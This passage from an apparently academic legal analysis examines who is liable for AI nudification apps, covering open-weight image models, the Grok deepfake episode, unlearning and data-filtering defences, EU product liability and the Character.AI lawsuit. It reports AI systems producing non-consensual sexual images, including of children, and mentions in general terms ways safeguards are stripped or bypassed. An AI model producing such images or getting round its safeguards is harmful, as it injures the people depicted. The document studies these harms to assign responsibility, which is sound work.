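A disguise like this is rarely complete, because customers have to learn somehow what the app does. Even if its advertisement fools a reviewer, the developer still has to attract the right buyers, perhaps through paid search terms, sites that link to the app or sample pictures shown after installation. All of this would count as evidence under the American rule on medical products. Under the AI Act, a paid advertisement or a sample picture should count as promotional material, but a customer's review falls outside the definition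 because it does not come from the provider. The Act's list of evidence also includes technical documentation, which might reveal the real purpose. But only high-risk systems have to have it, so the developer of a supposed photo editor may have written none.

European authorities would therefore find it easier to prove a hidden purpose if the AI Act's definition included a product's design and how it is sold. A nudification app has a fairly obvious purpose if it charges extra for nudes, buys advertisements targeting the word "undress" and has never blocked a request. The definition's existing list may allow an authority to reach that conclusion, but the developer's lawyers would have grounds to dispute it.

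Better evidence would not solve the problem of apps with mixed uses. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, reported finding 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could produce nude or scantily clad images of women. Some were face-swapping apps, which people also use to put their friends into film scenes. The developer of such an app may be content to take the money without having any view about nudity, so an investigator who obtained every company email might find nothing worse than indifference to how the app is used.

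The general assistant in case 4 is even further beyond the reach of a purpose test, because its maker describes it truthfully and there is no hidden purpose. In *Grokster*, the judges would not infer intent from a missing filter alone, so a legislature that wants companies like this one to have filters must require them directly, as the EU now does.

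## Where the harmful ability comes from, and who could have prevented its use

Proving what an app is for can settle whether its developer is responsible, but not whether the maker of the underlying model should have done more. A duty on that maker makes sense only if the app's harmful ability comes from the model and the maker could have curbed it without an unreasonable burden.

The ability to make fake nude images from photos is older than general-purpose models. According to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, one early undressing tool worked only on pictures of women because its makers had trained it only on those. By 2023, developers no longer had to create the ability themselves. Fortune (2023) reported, citing the research firm Graphika, that they could use open-source image models for free and get far better-looking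 results than a few years earlier.

### What runs underneath the apps

In a 2025 study, Gibson and colleagues showed how openly most nudification websites advertise and also looked at how the sites work. They gathered site names from campaign groups and online lists, and examined 20 sites in July 2024. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so their findings rest on what the operators advertise. Many of the sites refer to open-source models, but the researchers give no count.

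Five of the 20 sites also sold API access to their own nudification model, so that other people could resell it under a new name. A developer who rents one of these models has a supplier, but asking that supplier to add safeguards would be pointless, because they would block the product it sells.

ISD counted 181 websites in March 2026, which together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. It reports that such tools typically run on general-purpose image models that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, but does not say how many of the 181 sites use them.

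None of these studies measured how many apps rent a model and how many run downloaded weights. Downloaded weights are probably more common, since a site that rents its model can suddenly lose access, but this is a guess. The difference matters for any duty on model companies, because only companies that rent out their models can watch for abuse and stop it.

At least one wrapper on a rented model has been documented. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* describes a test in which researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman to an app from Apple's store. The app displayed a notice that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, might process the image. It then showed the woman naked from the waist up. The developer told the researchers that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", tightened the moderation settings and kept using Grok.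 The developer's surprise is a little hard to accept because the app's name described it as uncensored at the time.

The same researchers tested Grok's own app on an iPhone and an Android phone, and it blocked their attempts to undress women. So xAI had working protection in its own product, while a customer's product running on xAI's technology let the same kind of request through. This shows that a model company can protect people from abuse through its own product but leave them exposed to it through its customers' products, though one app can't show how often this happens.

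Another group of apps needs no special model. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched the two main app stores for face-swapping apps, which people mostly use for jokes. They found 420 and were able to test 155, using only AI-generated pictures. None of the apps was described as a nudification app, yet 109 accepted nude images without restriction and 16 refused only some. The other 30 passed.

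The nudity in these apps comes from a picture the user supplies, so cleaning the model's training data would not help. Checking uploads would help, and the app's developer can add that check. Zeng told Indicator that the underlying models were not designed to avoid this use, and that neither the developers nor Apple and Google were taking the necessary precautions.

### Who adds the ability to an open model

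A downloaded image model can often draw realistic people, but it may not draw a particular person well. Other users add that ability by training the model a little further on photographs of that person. They then share the resulting model, called a variant.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, measured this trade for the Oxford Internet Institute. They studied names, tags and download counts, and generated no images. On one model-sharing site they found 34,439 variants tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. They then checked by hand 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from that site and Hugging Face. The table shows how many appeared to be for depicting identifiable people.

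| Model family | Variants checked | For depicting identifiable people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) |

About 96% of the variants in the last column depicted women. But these figures measure supply, and a variant that imitates an actress can produce red-carpet pictures as well as nudes. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy", and 0.2% were tagged "nude". The tags probably understate the problem, because the site prohibits suggestive depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid these tags.

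Under the Commission's one-third rule, people who make variants of a model would hardly ever count as model providers, even though their retraining may be the step that makes the model useful for abusing a particular woman.

Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 49,874 images and videos from an anonymous forum where people ask strangers for sexual pictures of someone. They classified 24,105 of these as AI-made abuse, of which about 56% depicted people who were not celebrities. They then used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each item. It attributed 42.4% of the wholly synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model.

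These are the best figures available on which models people use for abuse, but they don't show which models nudification apps use. Most of these apps sell real photographs in which only the clothing has been changed. The detector can't reliably identify the model used to edit such images, so the researchers excluded all 2,363 of them from this part of the analysis.

The forum's users also differ from the apps' customers. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 360,000 posts written on two large forums between June and November 2025. On one, skilled users disliked commercial services and taught newcomers to run downloaded models on their own computers. On the other, promoters earned commission for steering people towards commercial apps. Open-weight models clearly dominate among the first group, but it is much less certain which models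 the second group's apps run on.

### Grok, where one group supplied everything

The Grok episode of early 2026 involved no such uncertainty, because Elon Musk's companies supplied the model, the chatbot and the social network. Virginia said in a lawsuit that Grok made image generation and editing available to all its users in December 2025 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). People could reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread.

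By the end of the month, many users were asking it to undress women. ISD found that the requests often became more degrading as a thread went on. Some of the resulting images showed children.

X's safety account first responded at the start of January by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Jaruszewski's *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026) reported on 7 January that Grok was still producing the images. Two days later X limited the chatbot's image features to paying subscribers. Free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and mobile app, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). On 14 January the company added safeguards against edits that undress people.

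Estimates of the scale vary because people counted different things.

| What the figure covers | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images over 11 days | 3 million, including 23,000 of children | Cui and colleagues repeat it without a method |
| Sexual images at the peak | 6,700 an hour | Daffalla and colleagues repeat it without a method |
| Requests on X to change a woman's clothes or appearance, November 2025 to 1 April 2026 | More than 428,000 | ISD's keyword search of posts |

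The first two estimates are inconsistent, because three million images in 11 days averages about 11,400 an hour, well above the other estimate's peak. One group of researchers may have used a broader definition of "sexualised" or sampled different days. ISD's method is clearer, but its figure counts requests and excludes any made outside X. By any of these estimates, a company monitoring its own service would have noticed the problem within a day or two.

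There is some evidence that few people were monitoring Grok's safety. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as low-risk.

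Virginia's attorney general goes further, alleging that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users. xAI, Musk's AI company, replies that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. It has also blamed users in court. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI sued a man in South Carolina in July for allegedly making child abuse material with Grok, while other people's lawsuits blamed the company.

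Later checks suggest that the January changes worked on X. When ISD looked again in late March, Grok appeared to have stopped producing the images, although users had made another 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March. Pictures from December were still online. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired journalists found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. Users could have made those images before the January changes, but a company that can block new images should also be able to find the ones already on its website.

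The investigations have been slow. The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act in January, and Vergnolle was still treating it as undecided on 3 December. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, also began its investigation in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Neither Ofcom nor the British and Irish data-protection authorities, which are also investigating, seem to have published a final decision. Clubic reports that before going public, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gave investors an estimate of more than €460 million for the legal risks connected with Grok.

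### Prevention while the company still runs the model

Hawkins and colleagues observe that sexual deepfakes are often harder to make with closed models because the companies that run them filter the output. Grok after 14 January is consistent with this, as are the 30 face-swapping apps that passed Daffalla's test. Small app developers already use these protections, so they don't require a breakthrough.

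The Tech Transparency Project found apps that would no longer generate nude images of a woman but would generate images of her in a bikini. The project counted this as a failure, but the EU's ban probably does not cover such images. A company has to choose which images its filter should block, and any measure of how well the filter works depends on that choice.

The evidence on account monitoring is the thinnest, and none of the studies described here measures how much abuse it prevents. xAI could sue a particular user partly because requests to Grok pass through xAI's own computers, and the company says it acts against accounts and notifies the police. But monitoring usually catches someone after the first image exists, and a banned user can try to open another account.

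Monitoring also reduces lawful users' privacy, because the company must inspect their pictures and may have to keep them. This loss is easier to justify for a public image editor than for a hospital that has rented a model under a contract forbidding the supplier to store anything.

Blocking nudity, by contrast, takes little away from most people. When a face-swapping app responded to a nude picture with a vague error, Daffalla and colleagues tried a clothed one, and counted the app as safe only if that worked. So some apps block nude swaps and still make the joke pictures their customers want. People who need lawful nudes lose more, but a company that rents out its model could serve them through separate accounts with consent checks. That seems a manageable burden for a business that already knows who its customers are.

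### What survives once the weights are public

Publishing the weights removes much of this protection. The company has no accounts to monitor, and *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) notes that people can easily remove checks on requests and results from an open-weight image model. Any lasting safeguard therefore has to be built into the weights.

One method, called concept unlearning, is to retrain a finished model so that it loses a concept, such as nudity. It has become the main technique for making open-weight image models safer. Many studies have found weaknesses in it, according to the same paper.

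The alternative is to keep the material out of the training data. Two experiments on this gave conflicting results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered the training data of language models, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining them. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of this hostile retraining, more than ten times as much as models with the best protection added after training.

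*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) is much more pessimistic about filtering for image models. It concludes that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. The researchers tested harmless substitutes, including a cartoon cat that the model could not draw when asked but learned to draw after a modest amount of retraining.

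I think the second experiment is the better guide to nudification. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that a lack of good data will be the main obstacle to undoing a filter. That may be true of obscure technical knowledge, but pictures of naked people are easy to find. And only one person has to retrain the model, because everyone else can download the variant.

Wan is a discouraging example. Its developers report that they filtered inappropriate content out of its training data, yet the detector in Cui's study attributed two-thirds of the abusive videos to it. This shows that a filtered model can still become the most popular one for making such videos, though the abuse might have been worse without the filter.

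*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) makes the best case for asking more of these developers anyway. A handful of open-weight models dominate the making of realistic abusive videos, so the choices of a few companies affect a large share of the harm. The paper concedes that no defence is perfect but argues that careful releases would make abuse substantially harder. This argument is more persuasive for video, where each new generation of models brings a real improvement, than for still pictures. As *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) points out, many older models whose makers did not filter their training data are still easy to obtain, and someone who wants a nude picture does not need the latest model.

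Withdrawing a model later achieves little. Cui and colleagues examined sexual model variants that forum users shared, nearly all through a single archive. Of the variants in that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once, but people could still download them.

A newer idea is to let people treat their photographs with a protective tool and to train models not to edit the treated photographs. According to *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), this protection would have to survive attempts to remove it from published weights. It would also have to leave the editing of untreated photographs unaffected, which is difficult because the same weights process both kinds. Part of the work would fall to potential victims, who would have to treat every photograph before someone copied it.

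Filtering the training data limits the model for everyone who uses it. A model trained without nude images may draw bodies badly, which matters to an art student but hardly at all to someone designing kitchens. If the model is open, the art student can fix this by retraining it. The basic difficulty with putting the safeguard in the weights is that an abuser can remove it in the same way.

### Who could have stopped it in each case

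In case 2, the nudification app on a rented image model, the developer could have blocked the images most easily but was making money from them. The model company could also have prevented most of them by running the same checks on every request, whatever settings the developer chose, and closing the account when the pattern became clear. The xAI example suggests that this may require little more than extending protection the company already has. It would also help honest developers, who might otherwise expose people to abuse because they don't know what their supplier's model can do.

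This assumes the supplier wants to prevent abuse. The developer might instead rent from another nudification business, as five of Gibson's 20 sites would have allowed. That business quite likely downloaded its model, which would make this an example of case 3 rather than case 2.

In case 3, the developer again could have prevented the harm but did not want to. The maker of the open-weight model could have made abuse harder before release by filtering the data and training the model to refuse. It could not have made abuse impossible, and after release it could do almost nothing. Many older models were in circulation, so a developer who could not abuse this one would probably have used another maker's. The people who retrain models for abuse and share them contribute more directly to the harm. A sharing site can act before copies spread if it checks variants before listing them, but it will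 usually be too late if it waits for complaints.

The maker's choices before release still matter, though. Publishing a powerful video model without any filtering is careless in a way that publishing one with a filter is not, even if somebody later undoes the filter.

Case 4 is the easiest because the maker of a general assistant controls the training, the product and the accounts, and doesn't need anyone else to cooperate. Grok's users chose to ask for the images, and many of them may have committed crimes, but the company could have refused all of those requests. The best evidence is the changes it made in mid-January, which it could have made before it offered image editing to everyone in December.

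## Must responsibility rest with one company, or can it be shared?

When an app running on xAI's model undressed the woman in a test picture, either the app's developer or xAI could have blocked the image. The AI Act normally assigns each system one provider, and Article 25 transfers that role from one company to another without dividing it. Under compensation law, by contrast, an injured person can often claim from every company that contributed to the harm.

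*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will replace the EU's main product-liability rules, which date from 1985. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if nobody was careless. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December, so the new rules also cover products launched on the 9th.

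### The model as a component

It was unclear whether software was a product under the 1985 rules. The new Directive treats it as one, whether people install it or use it through the cloud. Anyone who develops software counts as its manufacturer, including the provider of an AI system under the AI Act. A component can be any tangible or intangible item built into a product, or a digital service that the product needs to work.

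A rented image model easily fits that description, so the line between models and systems matters less here than it does for the ban on nudification apps, where it probably keeps model companies outside the ban. The Directive excludes mere information, along with e-books and bare source code. A model company could argue that a file of parameters is also mere information, but that argument seems weak because a model runs and produces images.

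If the app is defective, its developer is liable. The model company is also liable if a defect in its model caused the app's defect. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from an importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

If the victim cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The same rule applies to an app store only if it presents the app in a way that would make an average consumer think the store, or a trader under its control, was supplying it. The list does not include payment firms.

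### What kind of harm counts

Any injured person can claim, so the woman in a photograph need not have bought or used the app. But the Directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. Personal injury includes damage to psychological health if it is medically recognised and affects the victim's general state of health.

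Under the Directive, a woman may therefore have a claim if her doctor diagnoses depression after she finds fake nudes of herself, but she has none if she is just as distressed without a recognised illness. She would then have to rely on other law, such as data-protection rules or national rights to one's own image. Recital 16 of the European Union's 2026 amendment leaves those national remedies intact.

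The 58-year-old applicant whom a biased hiring tool ranked near the bottom is also not covered, because neither discrimination nor purely financial loss triggers liability by itself. The applicant would probably have to sue the employer under discrimination law, even if the fault lay in the tool or the model.

### Can an app be defective if it works as intended?

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The developer of a nudification app therefore cannot defend it by showing that it produces convincing nudes as intended. Intended purpose is only one factor the court must consider, along with the product's presentation, design and reasonably foreseeable use. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

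The claim could still fail because a user caused the harm deliberately. A kitchen knife is not defective just because somebody stabs a person with it, and a model company will say the same of a general image model. The Directive's preamble gives that argument some support. It counts misuse as foreseeable if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", giving inattentive workers and children as examples. Its explanation of when courts should presume a defect also refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Making sexual images of a colleague without her consent is predictable but unlikely to be lawful.

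The victim has a good argument against the app's developer, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. The preamble to the AI Act's ban on nudification apps mentions lasting psychological harm, so a breach of the ban should trigger this presumption, although no court has yet decided whether the ban counts as a product-safety requirement. A claim against the model company would be harder. The ban is unlikely to cover that company, so she probably could not use the presumption and would have to show that the model itself was less safe than the public could expect.

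Once a court has found a defect, the user's wrongdoing does not reduce the companies' liability, because that liability stays the same when a third party's act contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw.

The victim may also have trouble proving what happened inside the model. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This could reveal which model the app uses. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the defendant can try to rebut that presumption.

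The model company has a further defence if it can prove that the problem lay in the app's design. The company would have a good argument if the app's developer had told the model to ignore its usual limits. That argument would be less convincing if the company blocked the same requests in its own app but had never offered its customers the same protection.

### Who pays, in an invented example

Suppose a woman in case 2 becomes depressed after a colleague uses the app to make nude pictures of her. Her therapy costs €6,000, she loses €14,000 in earnings, and the court values her suffering at €20,000, for a total of €40,000. The court finds both the app and the rented model defective. Between the two companies, it assigns three-quarters of the responsibility for the harm to the developer and a quarter to the model company. The developer has only €5,000 left.

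| Rule | Developer's final cost | Model company's final cost | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer is liable | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 |
| Each company pays only its own share | €5,000 | €10,000 | €15,000 |
| Each company is liable for everything | €5,000 | €35,000 | €40,000 |

The European Union (2024) chose the option in the bottom row. Article 12 of the Directive makes companies responsible for the same damage liable "jointly and severally", so the victim can demand the full €40,000 from either. She would sensibly choose the model company. It could then try to recover the developer's €30,000 share under national law, but it would get only €5,000 and so pay €25,000 more than its own share.

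A contract between the model company and the developer does not change what the victim can claim, because she never agreed to it. The company's terms may forbid sexual images and require the developer to cover any losses. They might entitle the company to recover all €40,000 from the developer, but a developer with €5,000 could pay little of that. By contrast, under Article 25(2) of the AI Act, a supplier can escape its duty to cooperate by clearly excluding high-risk use.

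As an exception for small suppliers, a company that builds another firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from that firm, if the firm was a small business when it launched the software. The victim could still sue either company.

The Directive covers businesses in the supply chain, so the colleague is liable only under other laws. He too may owe her the whole sum, but many users like him will be anonymous or unable to pay.

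### When the model was free

In case 3, the developer downloaded the model. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university group that gave its model away would owe the victim nothing under it. The developer who built the model into a paid app is liable for the whole app, including any defect in the model.

A company that publishes weights for commercial reasons is less clearly protected, because a free product can still be part of a business. A model may not qualify as open source if its licence restricts its use, because the preamble describes open-source software as software that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute.

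Retraining can move liability to whoever does it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes a manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's purpose or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A day of fine-tuning could meet that test, although it falls far short of the Commission's one-third rule. The original maker could then argue that its own version did not have the defect. A hobbyist who shares such a variant for free would probably avoid this liability, because it applies only to commercial supply.

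### Late national laws and an abandoned directive

A directive requires governments to change national law, so a victim normally has to sue a company under the national rules that implement it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey written less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished implementing the directive. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to adopt their laws in the autumn, so more countries have probably finished since.

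The amount a victim receives will also vary by country, because member states decide whether to compensate pain and suffering and how to calculate the compensation. In a country that awarded nothing for pain and suffering, the woman in the example would get €20,000 instead of €40,000.

Apps on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially modifies an app can bring it under the new ones. This matters for products that change every few weeks.

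In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The proposal could have helped the rejected job applicant because it was not limited to physical and psychological injury. It would still have required proof of somebody's fault, so it was no substitute for the no-fault rules.

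### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American test of whether companies along the chain can share responsibility was a lawsuit over Character.AI, a chatbot app in which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of using the app. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models.

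Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claims against Google go ahead on two grounds, one of which was that Google might be liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable only if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the component into a product that became defective as a result.

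Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that Google's cloud service had supplied chips that the product could not exist without. The court thought these allegations were enough at this stage. It would not have been enough to allege that the app used technology similar to what Google had already made public.

The other ground was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its own language models. Routine business services do not count as substantial help, but the court accepted that Google had allegedly tailored its services to this customer.

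The distinction between routine and tailored help would help with the two nudification cases. In case 3, a cloud company that rents the same machines to everyone has a fairly good defence against a claim of aiding. A model company has a much weaker defence if it knows what an app does and helps the developer tune the model. The maker of an open-weight model would get less protection from the remark about public technology, because the developer in case 3 uses that maker's actual model rather than a similar one.

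The ruling shows what a victim may be allowed to try to prove. At that stage the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true, and it left open whether the chatbot's output was protected speech. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product* notes that the court tied the harmful conversations to alleged design defects in the app, which helped it treat the case as one about a product.

In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle without a trial, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the settlement covered Google and the founders as well as the app's maker. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas also settled, but the court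 documents did not disclose any terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). So nobody outside the agreement knows how the defendants divided the cost, the detail that would have been most useful to other courts.

A similar claim might do better under the EU Directive than one about nudification, because no malicious user is involved in causing the injury. The Directive also expressly treats children's behaviour as foreseeable and counts a diagnosed psychological illness as damage.

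### Lawsuits over images made with Grok

A lawsuit filed in California in March 2026 is closer to case 2. Three teenagers sued xAI over sexual images that a man had made from their photographs (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). The complaint, citing law enforcement, says he used an unnamed app that relied on xAI's model. He did not use Grok or X. The complaint accuses xAI of licensing its technology to app makers, often abroad, so that it could "outsource the liability".

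Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing the teenagers, says that such apps sent their requests to xAI's own servers. If the teenagers can prove this, xAI will find it harder to argue that it only sold a tool and didn't know how it was used afterward. The claims rest on California law and on federal laws against child abuse material and trafficking. Adult victims cannot use the laws on child abuse material, so the claims may not settle much about them.

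Women depicted in sexual deepfakes have brought a separate proposed class action against xAI. A federal judge in California refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling is procedural and does not decide who is responsible for the images.

Virginia and Oregon's November lawsuits concern the companies' own conduct towards consumers. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), both states accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon adds that the companies broke its trade-practices law simply by putting Grok on offer without enough protection against abuse. That argument resembles the EU's safeguards test but relies on general consumer law instead of a rule about AI. If it succeeds, other states could try it without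 waiting for new legislation.

### Does sharing responsibility let everyone escape?

Scholars worried about divided responsibility for software long before general-purpose models existed. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to a program and it can be hard to find anyone clearly to blame when it fails. She recommended strict liability for faulty software, partly so that victims would not have to identify who was to blame.

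Cobbe, Veale and Singh apply the problem to companies in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). They argue that an AI product's behaviour often results from several organisations working together, each controlling a part and depending on the others. They also describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved. For example, the hiring firm in case 1 knows which company it rents the model from but may not know who labelled the training data. On this view, a law that makes one provider responsible may choose a company that cannot see or change what went wrong.

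The usual objection to sharing responsibility is that each company can blame another. Widder and Nafus found something like this when they interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Because the engineers built separate modules, many saw the eventual harms as the responsibility of someone earlier or later in the chain. In the Grok case, the app's developer similarly pleaded ignorance of the model, and xAI blamed users.

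I think the objection is right about duties to prevent harm and mostly wrong about compensation. If a law required the hiring firm and the model company to test the tool for age bias together, each might wait for the other. Somebody has to sign the conformity assessment, and it is sensible for Article 25 to specify which company. But when companies are jointly liable, blaming another company does not reduce what the victim can collect. The two companies can argue about their shares after she has been paid.

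Joint liability can also change what a company does to prevent harm. Suppose the model company faces ten claims a year like the one in the example, each involving a different developer, and a filter costing €100,000 a year would prevent eight of them. If the company paid only its own share of €10,000 per claim, the filter would save it €80,000 a year, which is less than the filter costs. Under joint liability the company pays €35,000 per claim, so the filter would save it €280,000 a year and be worth buying.

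A supplier that has to cover the liability of customers that go bankrupt could refuse to serve small developers, including honest ones. It could ask them to carry insurance, but that would be a significant expense for a two-person firm. I would accept this burden on small developers for a general image model, because checking who rents the model is one of the few precautions that only the supplier can take. For a text model whose customers mostly write marketing copy, the extra checks would protect hardly anyone.

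Joint liability does not help a victim if none of the liable companies can pay. In case 3, the model may come from volunteers whom the Directive exempts, and the developer may be anonymous. The three-year limit for bringing a claim does not start until the victim knows, or should know, whom she can sue, but she may never find out. The Directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes for such victims, preferably without public money.
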